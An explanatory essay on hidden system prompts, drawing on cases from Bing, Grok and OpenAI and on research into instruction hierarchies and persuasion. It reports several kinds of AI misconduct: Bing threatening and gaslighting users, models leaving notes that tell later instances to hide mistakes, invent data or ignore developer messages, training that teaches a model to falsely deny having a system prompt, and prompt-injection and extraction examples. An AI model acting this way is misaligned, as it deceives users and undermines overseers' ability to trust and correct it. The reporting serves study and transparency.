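Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released under its own name. The chatbot's hidden instructions required it to keep its internal name, "Sydney", secret and to avoid replies that violate copyright, according to TechYes.

The chatbot nevertheless told some users the name. If a user mentioned it first, the chatbot often responded angrily and insisted that only its developers could use it. In one conversation it threatened a user after learning that he tested AI systems for weaknesses. In another it would not admit a simple mistake. It sometimes tried to persuade users that they were confused, for instance by suggesting that a virus was making their phone show the wrong date. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, and its software deleted some replies before users could finish reading them.

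The prompt probably explains why the chatbot treated its name as a secret. It doesn't directly explain the threats, since neither of those two instructions involves threatening anyone. Kralisch suggests that the rules caused the threats indirectly, by providing evidence of an unhinged character who would break them. The obvious alternative explanation is training, but as Kralisch and Petillo discuss, outsiders did not know what Microsoft had done to the model to give it these habits.

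To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to give Microsoft's rules to a model with different training, or give the same model a prompt with no rules. No such result is public. The limit on conversation length fits Kralisch's account, because less evidence of a bad character can build up in a shorter conversation. It fits the training account equally well if the training covered only short conversations.

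Later products are some evidence against the simplest version of Kralisch's theory. Claude and ChatGPT now receive thousands of words of rules and seldom behave like Sydney. If rules alone brought out a rebellious character, these assistants should behave much worse than Bing did. A defender could reply that post-training now includes many examples of an assistant following instructions, so a list of rules may have become evidence for an obedient character. If so, the same hidden text can have opposite effects on two models that were trained differently.

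### Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides a better record because its prompt changed several times in 2025.

| Month | Prompt or model change | What Grok did | xAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A reported instruction not to name certain public figures as the biggest spreaders of misinformation | Left them out of its answers | Blamed an employee who had not asked for approval |
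| May | An unauthorized instruction to take the "white genocide" narrative seriously | Made racially charged statements | Published its prompts |
| Early July | New instructions about biased media and politically incorrect claims | Used antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler" | Removed an instruction and published an explanation |
| Mid-July | Release of a new model, Grok 4 | Searched for Musk's opinions and repeated the "MechaHitler" name | Added instructions |

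The February case is the simplest. Katz's *The Hidden Impact of System Prompts in AI Interactions* describes the reported instruction, which applied to the "thinking" mode of Grok 3. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI employee, attributed it to a colleague who thought it "would help" and had not asked anyone to confirm the change. The output closely matched the instruction, so there is little need to look for a cause in training.

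In May, someone at xAI again changed Grok's prompt without permission. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that a person who wanted to alter a chatbot's output very quickly and didn't care about side effects would likely change its prompt. Platformer contrasts this with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic gave an artificial obsession using a more controlled method. After the incident, xAI posted Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised to keep them up to date.

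The published text showed that even the authorized prompt encouraged distrust. TechYes reports that the prompt described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and instructed it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". When users asked for an explanation of a post on X, a separate prompt instructed Grok to provide "truthful and based insights".

In early July, xAI strengthened this part of Grok's prompt, telling it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported the change and an apparent shift to the right in Grok's answers. Lucas Hansen, who co-founded a nonprofit that studies AI, told the magazine that Grok had always leaned further right than other chatbots. Grok began producing antisemitic messages the same week.

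Willison first guessed that these two lines were responsible. A few days later, xAI blamed different text, including a sentence describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That sentence was missing from the published prompts, so Willison's guess was reasonable but relied on an incomplete record.

The software developer Ian Bicking argued that the prompt alone couldn't explain Grok's behaviour. Other companies' models can't be pushed into racism by a small change of wording, he said, so Grok's training must have left it closer to such behaviour. His claim is too strong if it covers all other models, since harmful roles greatly increased the share of harmful answers from the three open models in *The Assistant Axis*. But those prompts directly assigned a character likely to comply, whereas the sentence that xAI blamed was an instruction to be blunt, and Grok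 produced something far worse.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both sides can be right. Suppose a sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of an extremist character by 1,000. If training has left those odds at one in a million, the sentence raises the probability to about 0.1%. If training has left them at one in a thousand, it raises the probability to 50%. Removing the sentence would stop most of the trouble in the second model, so the prompt was a cause. But the same sentence would have done little visible harm in the first model, so training was also a cause, and neither has a fixed share of the blame.

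Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, had two further problems. When a user asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found a viral joke about the earlier incident, and answered "MechaHitler". When a user asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts on the subject. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but that, as xAI's Grok 4, it could look up what the company or Musk had said.

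The surname case shows that search results are also part of the prompt. Grok's earlier output had become a joke on the web, and a search brought the joke into the context as a description of Grok. No one at xAI had written that description, and the people who spread it were not trying to instruct a model. In the Musk case, the prompt may have supplied the name and the company, but the model supplied the link from these to Musk's opinions.

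xAI fixed both problems with more instructions. One told Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its identity and to rely on "the identity you already know". That second instruction works only if training has given the model a suitable identity to fall back on.

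In 2026, Grok's prompt still had a rule, quoted by in.gr, against searching for Musk's views when a user asks for a personal opinion on a controversial political question. Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine*, a company's analysis of leaked prompts, reports that by Grok 4.3 xAI had replaced the wording about political incorrectness with "not partisan, maximally truth-seeking". That wording shows what xAI asked for, but Grok's answers could still lean one way. xAI kept the rule about Musk's views for almost a year, which suggests that either training had not stopped Grok from searching for them or xAI did not want to risk removing the rule to find out.

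### The goblins

In April 2026, readers of OpenAI's instructions for Codex noticed a rule that the model must never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the rule appeared in a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub with Codex's source code. The model had in fact been talking about goblins, as readers of Nardo on forum notices could have guessed from the rule.

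OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins to a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. One option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt describing a playful and wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The part of the prompt that OpenAI quotes does not mention goblins. During training, however, OpenAI rewarded replies that suited this personality, and unintentionally gave higher rewards for metaphors about creatures. When the company compared replies to the same tasks, those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

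After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI saw no reason for alarm at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company found that replies with the Nerdy prompt made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Goblin mentions per reply were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the Nerdy prompt as without it.

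Training created the habit that the prompt brought out, though that ratio makes the prompt look like the cause. OpenAI tracked replies with and without the Nerdy prompt during training. It gave the reward only when the prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 4% to 8%, the rate without it might double from 0.05% to 0.1%. The rate would be 80 times higher with the prompt both before and after, even though the model had become more likely to mention goblins in either case.

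OpenAI used some of the model's own replies as examples for later training, which could reinforce the habit. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the uses of "frog" were legitimate.

After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy option. This is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the original prompt. OpenAI added the rule to Codex as a temporary remedy.

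This is the clearest of the product cases because OpenAI could examine the rewards, the training examples and the prompts together. The account still lacks the most direct test, which would be retraining the same model without the faulty reward. OpenAI also gives no figures for how well the Codex rule worked.

A user who had seen only the extracted rule would have known that OpenAI wanted fewer goblins, but not why the model produced them. The same is probably true of other odd rules. An instruction that forbids a phrase may correct something that training encouraged, but the prompt doesn't include that explanation.

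### Instructions that a model writes for itself

People wrote the hidden instructions in all these cases, but in September 2026 OpenAI described one that a model had written. OpenAI published this account and five others of unexpected behaviour with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such cases.

On long tasks, a model can run out of room for text. The software then has it summarize its progress, removes the older text, and lets the model continue from the summary, which therefore serves as a prompt for the rest of the task. An unreleased model from OpenAI's Astra family was writing such a summary of a coding task when it added a passage unrelated to coding. The model wrote that the reader was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots", did not answer to corporations or governments, and should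 regard the user as an equal.

After the summary, the model went back to the coding task. It did not mention the new persona, and OpenAI observed no difference in its behaviour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*.

The passage resembles the prompts that people post online to get chatbots to ignore their rules. A summary written as instructions to an AI may have resembled these prompts closely enough that the model continued in their style. If so, the passage reflects the documents the model learned from and need not express any wish to be free. OpenAI found no obvious way the behaviour would have earned a higher reward in training, so it is less likely, though still possible, that the model learned it through reinforcement learning.

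The lack of effect fits the earlier evidence that a prompted role can be shallow. It could also mean that the coding task gave the persona no chance to matter. A better test would have been a request that the ordinary assistant refuses.

OpenAI found 27 summaries with unrelated instructions of this kind, according to *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. One included an instruction for the next instance of the model to ignore messages from the developer. The incident occurred on July 18, and OpenAI discovered it on August 9. The company called the behaviour extremely rare and warned readers not to use its examples to estimate how often such things happen.

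Another of the six reports describes instructions with a clearer purpose. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found summaries in which the model told its later self to conceal mistakes or other misconduct. In one, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked. In another, an agent noticed that the versions of some sources didn't match their labels and told its later self not to mention it. Mediafax reports that such instructions appeared in 2.15% of the monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

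These notes sound less dramatic than the declaration of independence, but they are more worrying because they relate directly to the task, and the model that reads them has lost much of the earlier text that might have contradicted them. Publishing a company's system prompts would not reveal such instructions, because they do not exist until the task is under way, so someone has to monitor the summaries.

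### What companies publish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* compared the main developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading chatbots. It found none for the leading chatbots of OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. The table adds later information from Willison and Gizmodo.

| Company | What it publishes | Known gaps |
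|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, with a record of changes | Descriptions of tools; the policy does not cover the programming interface |
| xAI | Prompts for several versions and features of Grok, including text it adds for developers | The text it blamed for the July 2025 incident |
| OpenAI | Instructions for Codex | Prompts for ChatGPT and the hidden text in its programming interface |
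| Google | No prompts for Gemini | The whole system prompt |

The Future of Life Institute describes xAI's prompt releases as regular, but in 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. He did not explain why he left xAI out. In 2025 he had criticized xAI for updating its collection of prompts by hand, and suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

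A company can also be more transparent about one product than another. Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's chat apps but keeps the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant, closed. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompts but makes the source code of Codex, its own coding assistant, public.

Governments have started to ask companies for system prompts, but they generally don't require companies to publish them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign its safety chapter to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report describing how they intend a model to behave. Under Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, this description includes the model's principles, how it should rank different instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt.

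A US executive order of July 2025 requires language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Schaul (2026) says in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that this phrase led some Democrats to fear that AI would begin to tilt to the right. A supplier may disclose the system prompt to show how it has handled ideological judgments, but it may instead provide other documents, such as specifications or evaluations.

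Neither approach would establish whether a model is neutral. Training can bias a model's answers even when it is prompted to be balanced, so experiments on hidden instructions have to measure the answers themselves.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Companies have two main reasons to keep prompts secret, one of which is to prevent imitation. A good prompt may take a lot of work to write, as OpenAI's consultations with teachers suggest, but a competitor can copy it in seconds. Publication can make copying even easier, as when xAI released its prompts under a licence that lets others reuse them.

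The other reason is misuse, since someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can look for requests that it fails to cover. In a guide for its own users, *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, the University of California, San Francisco says that OpenAI withholds its system instructions for several reasons, including "valid concerns about security and misuse". This is the university's account, not a statement by OpenAI.

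Both arguments would be stronger if the prompts stayed secret. Johnson obtained long texts from the most popular chatbots as a hobby, and a competitor or determined attacker could presumably do the same. Secrecy then mainly affects ordinary users, who have no reason to look for the prompts. It still hinders attackers somewhat, because an extracted text may be incomplete or out of date. A company could reasonably withhold a few lines about detecting abuse and publish the rest.

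Users have a more direct interest in the rules that shape opinions. Johnson told the Post that a model is sometimes not really honest with the user because someone has instructed it to behave that way. A person who asks Grok about misinformation, for instance, would want to know about an instruction to leave certain people out. Developers have a practical interest too. Willison objected to GPT-5's hidden text because he wanted to know everything that went into a model he was building on. He said he would mind such text much less if he could read it.

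Publishing a prompt also helps outsiders find out what it does. When OpenAI explained the goblins, it included a short command that starts Codex without the goblin rule. OpenAI offered the command as a joke for people who missed the creatures, but anyone can use it to give the same model the same task with and without the rule and compare how often they appear. Nobody outside OpenAI can make as clean a comparison for a line in ChatGPT's prompt.

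## Experiments on hidden instructions and their effects on answers and users

Researchers who can write a model's system prompt can test a hidden instruction by adding or removing it, as with Codex's goblin rule. Their experiments show how hidden text changes a model's answers and, in a few cases, what users think afterwards.

### The same fact in two places

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if a model is told which group its user belongs to in the system prompt or in the user's own message ("I am a Christian"). They used a larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 50 groups, such as socialists, union leaders and people with chronic illnesses. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

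A sentiment classifier scored how negative each text was. For every group described, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative texts written for different audiences, then averaged the gaps:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the negativity of the text about group $j$ written for audience $i$. If the text about centrists scores 0.7 when written for socialists and 0.1 when written for the friendliest audience, the gap for centrists is 0.6. The table shows how much higher the bias was when the system prompt identified the user than when users identified themselves.

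| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

When the system prompt said the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists claim to be moderate but help to preserve inequality. When it said the user was a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists often lack courage. When the users stated their politics themselves, both got nearly the same neutral description of centrists as people who borrow from left and right.

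But the conditions differed in more than position, because only the system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows this instruction might describe centrists as a socialist would, wherever the instruction appeared. Some models wrote as members of the group, with openings such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". The extra instruction could also explain why the larger models showed bigger differences, since they may follow it better. To isolate the effect of position, an experiment would have to put exactly the same text in both places.

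In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios. In one about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user was described as Black in the user's message. When that description was in the system prompt instead, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and answered in an imitation of Black American speech. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. These two rankings put five of the six pairs of cases in the same order and one in the opposite order, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

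On average, both placements moved the rankings away from those the model gave with no information about the user. The system prompt moved them somewhat further in five of the six models. But any change of wording can reorder close cases, and the experiment had no condition that added an irrelevant fact, so it is hard to say how much of the movement came from the user's identity.

The results are still relevant to products that remember their users, because such a product may put a stored fact about the user in the hidden text, along with an instruction to adapt to it. On this evidence, two people can then get quite different accounts of the same subject without either of them knowing.

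Changing the whole system prompt can also make little difference. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, replaced its ChatGPT-style system prompt with shortened ones modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, and failure rates did not change systematically. All three prompts described a general-purpose assistant. The comparison used only 50 samples, so it could have missed a modest effect.

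*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested what a system prompt changes by keeping each user's request fixed and varying the system prompt, with 3,370 test items and 13 models. It also ran 28 to 30 requests on each of three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra.

The terms in the title come from signal detection theory, which separates how readily someone raises an alarm from how well they can tell real threats from false ones. Suppose a language model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. A stricter system prompt might raise these figures to 93% and 31%. Under the standard signal detection model, the language model tells the two kinds of request apart equally well in both cases, and only its threshold for refusing has changed, much as in the film-review experiments. If the finding holds generally, a company that adds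 a line about caution to its prompt will mostly get more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

### How developers train a ranking of instructions

The system prompt has priority over the user's message only because of training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Instruction Hierarchy* how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to give priority first to text from the developer, then to text from the user, and then to anything a software tool returned, such as a web page. They argued that models had often given all of these the same priority, which let a stranger's web page take control of someone's email assistant.

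In some training examples, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one, and in others it wasn't. To make the compatible examples, the researchers had a language model write a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" and split it into parts such as "write a poem" and "use Spanish". They put the parts in separate messages and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. This taught it to follow harmless instructions from the user.

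When instructions conflicted, researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instructions. For example, if a user asks for last night's basketball score and the search result contains both the score and an order to email the conversation to a stranger, the model should give only the score. When the model could not just ignore the conflicting text, they trained it to refuse.

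Some of the target answers came from context distillation, which Askell and colleagues had used to train a model to behave as if a prompt were present. For tasks such as summarizing, the researchers added a warning that any instructions inside the text were only data. They discarded the answers in which the model still obeyed the planted instruction, then removed the warning and trained the model on the remaining answers.

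The trained model was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. It was also over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to drop its safety rules), even though its training included none. But it also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

In one training example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks what the first message of the chat says, and the target answer is "This is the first message of the chat". That is false, because the system message came before it. Wallace and colleagues included such examples to stop people from extracting confidential prompts, but they also trained the model to truthfully answer basic questions about its setup, such as whether it had a browser. Because a model can be trained to deny having a system message, a chatbot's statement that it has no hidden instructions is poor evidence that it has none.

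OpenAI now sets out the ranking in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level. A small number of "root" and "system" rules rank highest, and neither developers nor users can override them. One of these rules stops the model helping someone to build a bomb. Developers outrank users, and defaults that either can change rank lowest. For example, the model should normally agree when a user asks it to make fun of them, because the policy against abuse has lower authority than the user's request.

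OpenAI reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. The release note, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions no change to the ranking.

Training a model to follow such a ranking is still difficult. In *IH-Challenge*, another OpenAI paper, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can fail a test because it misjudged which instruction had priority or because it could not carry out the instruction. A model can also learn to refuse too much, which looks like obedience to the higher-ranked text. They designed a reinforcement-learning dataset to avoid these problems, and training on it raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

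### Whether models keep to the ranking

Most tests of the ranking use harmless conflicts, because a model could refuse a dangerous request due to its safety training rather than because of who gave the instruction. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory instructions. In one example, the system prompt asked for at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. They tested each combination twice, swapping which instruction was in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 tests.

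The table shows how often six models followed an instruction given on its own, and how often they followed the system prompt's instruction when it conflicted with another. The last two columns show the effect of adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt, and of labelling the two instructions and stating in the user's message which one takes priority.

| Model | Instruction alone | Conflict | Conflict, emphasized | Conflict, labelled |
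|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

The models could follow each instruction and usually apply a priority that the prompt spelled out, but they did not reliably favor an instruction because it was in the system prompt. Once the instructions had labels, stating the priority in the user's message worked slightly better for all six models than stating it in the system prompt, which is further evidence that the words mattered more than their position.

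OpenAI's two models did best in the plain conflict. Geng and colleagues attribute some of the models' behaviour to training on the instruction hierarchy. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in only 12% of cases. When it did, it followed the user's instruction less than 1% of the time, but about half of those answers satisfied neither instruction.

These low scores are partly excusable, because a request for a short blog post is about as reasonable as an instruction to write a long one, and a helpful person might well treat the developer's length rule as a default. All six models also favoured some outputs over others, such as lowercase over capitals, so whether they followed the system prompt could depend on what it asked for.

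In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added a control for this by also putting both conflicting instructions in the user's message. They tested 41 harmless conflicts on eight open models. If a model follows an instruction 30% of the time in the user's message and 50% of the time in the system prompt, placing it in the system prompt has added 20 percentage points.

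By this measure, the system prompt added 45 points for Gemma-4-31B and about 20 each for gpt-oss-20b and a smaller Gemma 4 model. It made almost no difference for two other Gemma models. One of them, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate place for a system prompt, so its software puts that text in the user's message. With Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models, an instruction did 15 to 29 points worse in the system prompt than in the user's message. Across all the ways of phrasing the conflicts, the rate at which models followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

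Balp-Straffon and colleagues could also predict whether the system prompt or the user would win from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations just before it began to answer. A classifier using these activations was right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for one given only the type of conflict and the prompt's phrasing of it. Adding a suitable vector to the activations raised the system prompt's share of wins from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. So although the model usually sides with the user, its activations still contain a signal about the conflict that an engineer can use to change the result. However, the direction that best predicted the winner hardly worked for steering, and the steering experiment covered only this model.

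Newer commercial models do much better in *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a test by staff at the security company HiddenLayer. In 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, 32 model configurations followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, and an open Qwen 3 model scored 60.4%.

The difference from *Control Illusion* probably reflects better training, but the tests are not equivalent. *Control Illusion* required models to complete the task in a specified form, whereas many system prompts in *IH-Benchmark* forbid something, such as a particular word, so a model can pass by refusing. Adding clauses to the system prompt, such as an order to ignore attempts to override it, raised the average pass rate from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of direct requests to break a rule. Models were good at staying on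 a permitted subject, but they complied only 53.2% of the time when a system prompt banned all use of software tools.

Models that handle two sources of instructions well do not handle many as well. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on conflicting instructions with more than two privilege levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although human checks suggest that at least about 80% is achievable. This matters for AI agents because they may take instructions from several people and programs at once.

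Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and training a model on those judgments could also teach it to wrongly put the user's instructions ahead of its system prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models tended to prefer answers that followed the user and violated the system prompt. On a set of examples where the two often conflicted, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

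If training succeeds, it makes whatever the system prompt contains harder for users to override. That protects against a user talking a banking chatbot into revealing someone's data, but it also makes a slant added by the operator harder to remove. The Model Spec's top-level rules limit what an operator can demand, but a preference for one side of an ordinary political argument is much harder to recognize as a violation than a request for help building a bomb.

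### What a slanted assistant does to its users

A slanted answer may have no effect on a reader who disagrees with it, so researchers also have to test how answers affect people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 participants in an online experiment to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to argue for one side. Afterwards, all participants answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

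The assistant shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and their answers in the survey. The survey result is more important, because people may accept a suggested sentence in a post just to save effort. But participants took the survey right after writing, so the experiment does not show whether the change lasted. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports that a biased model can also influence political decisions.

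Participants in this kind of study can't easily notice the slant. Each person sees only their own suggestions, and a suggestion that social media keeps families in touch looks ordinary. The slant becomes clear when someone compares many people's suggestions, which the researchers can do but users of a product normally can't.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues to find out how much a prompt adds to a model's ability to persuade. Prompting increased persuasiveness by as much as 27%, and post-training by as much as 51%. Both had more potential to increase persuasiveness than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual.

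These are relative increases. If a conversation with an ordinary prompt moved opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 27% increase would bring the shift to about 10 points. The original 8 points would come from the model's existing ability to argue a case, so a hidden prompt that only set which side the model argued could have a large effect without any clever persuasive technique.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The methods that made the models more persuasive did so by getting them to use more information, but these methods also systematically made the claims less accurate. An outsider who suspects that a chatbot is trying to persuade people can therefore look for an increase in false claims, though an honest but careless model would also make more of them.

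*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with three groups of people: online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. If AI also out-persuades experts outside the experiments, a company could make its chatbot as persuasive as a very good debater and direct it with a short hidden instruction.

None of these studies measured a real product's hidden prompt. Researchers choose prompts and subjects that should produce a visible effect, whereas a slanted line in a product's prompt would sit among thousands of words about tools and formatting. People in an experiment also have to finish the conversation, while a user can ignore the chatbot or change the subject. These differences suggest that a product would have a smaller effect per conversation. But people may use the same assistant every day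 for years, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. The experiments make it likely that a company could shift some users' opinions through hidden text, but they don't estimate how much any existing product does so.

A company could test how a hidden instruction affects users by running a randomized experiment in its product. It would give some users the ordinary prompt and others the same prompt without that instruction, then survey both groups weeks later. Outsiders can't do this without the company's help, so they have to rely on the model's answers.

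### Detecting a prompt from its answers

A company's secret prompt still changes how likely each answer is, and an outsider can test for that change. In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues developed Prompt Detective, a method for people who suspect that another service has copied their system prompt. It compares answers from the suspect service with answers from a model running the known prompt, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

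A permutation test is one standard way to make such a comparison. The tester asks both systems the same questions and measures how much the two groups of answers differ, for example in average length or in the frequency of a phrase. A program then shuffles all the answers into two random groups thousands of times and measures the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than in 95% of the shuffles, the tester concludes that the systems differ. When the systems are identical, this conclusion is wrongly reached 5% of the time.

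The chance of missing a real difference depends on its size and the number of answers. Suppose a hidden line raises the frequency of a phrase from 10% to 20%. With 200 answers from each system, the test would detect this about 80% of the time. If the line raised the frequency only from 10% to 11%, the tester would need nearly 15,000 answers from each system for the same chance of detecting it.

Levin and colleagues report that even minor changes to a system prompt produce measurably different answers. This makes changes easier to detect but also makes a positive result harder to interpret. Many hidden prompts contain the current date, so a sufficiently sensitive test might find a difference between Monday and Tuesday even if the company had changed nothing else. Repeated testing also adds false alarms, and someone who tests an unchanged product every day at the 5% level should expect about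 18 a year.

A test can also miss an important instruction if none of its questions trigger it. The instruction that kept certain public figures out of Grok's answers about misinformation would probably have had no visible effect when Grok was asked for a recipe. A tester who suspects such an instruction should ask about the subject it covers in several ways. If no difference appears, the tester has learned only that any effect on those questions is probably too small for the sample to detect.

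This method is harder to use for checking an extracted prompt than for detecting a copied one. The tester would need to run the extracted text on the same model as the product, but the version available to developers may have different training or, as Willison found with GPT-5, its own hidden text. The two sets of answers could then differ even if the extracted prompt were exact.

When a product's prompt is secret, as ChatGPT's is, an outsider can ask it the same set of questions every week and save the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would show that something had changed, though not whether it was the prompt, the training or the sampling settings.
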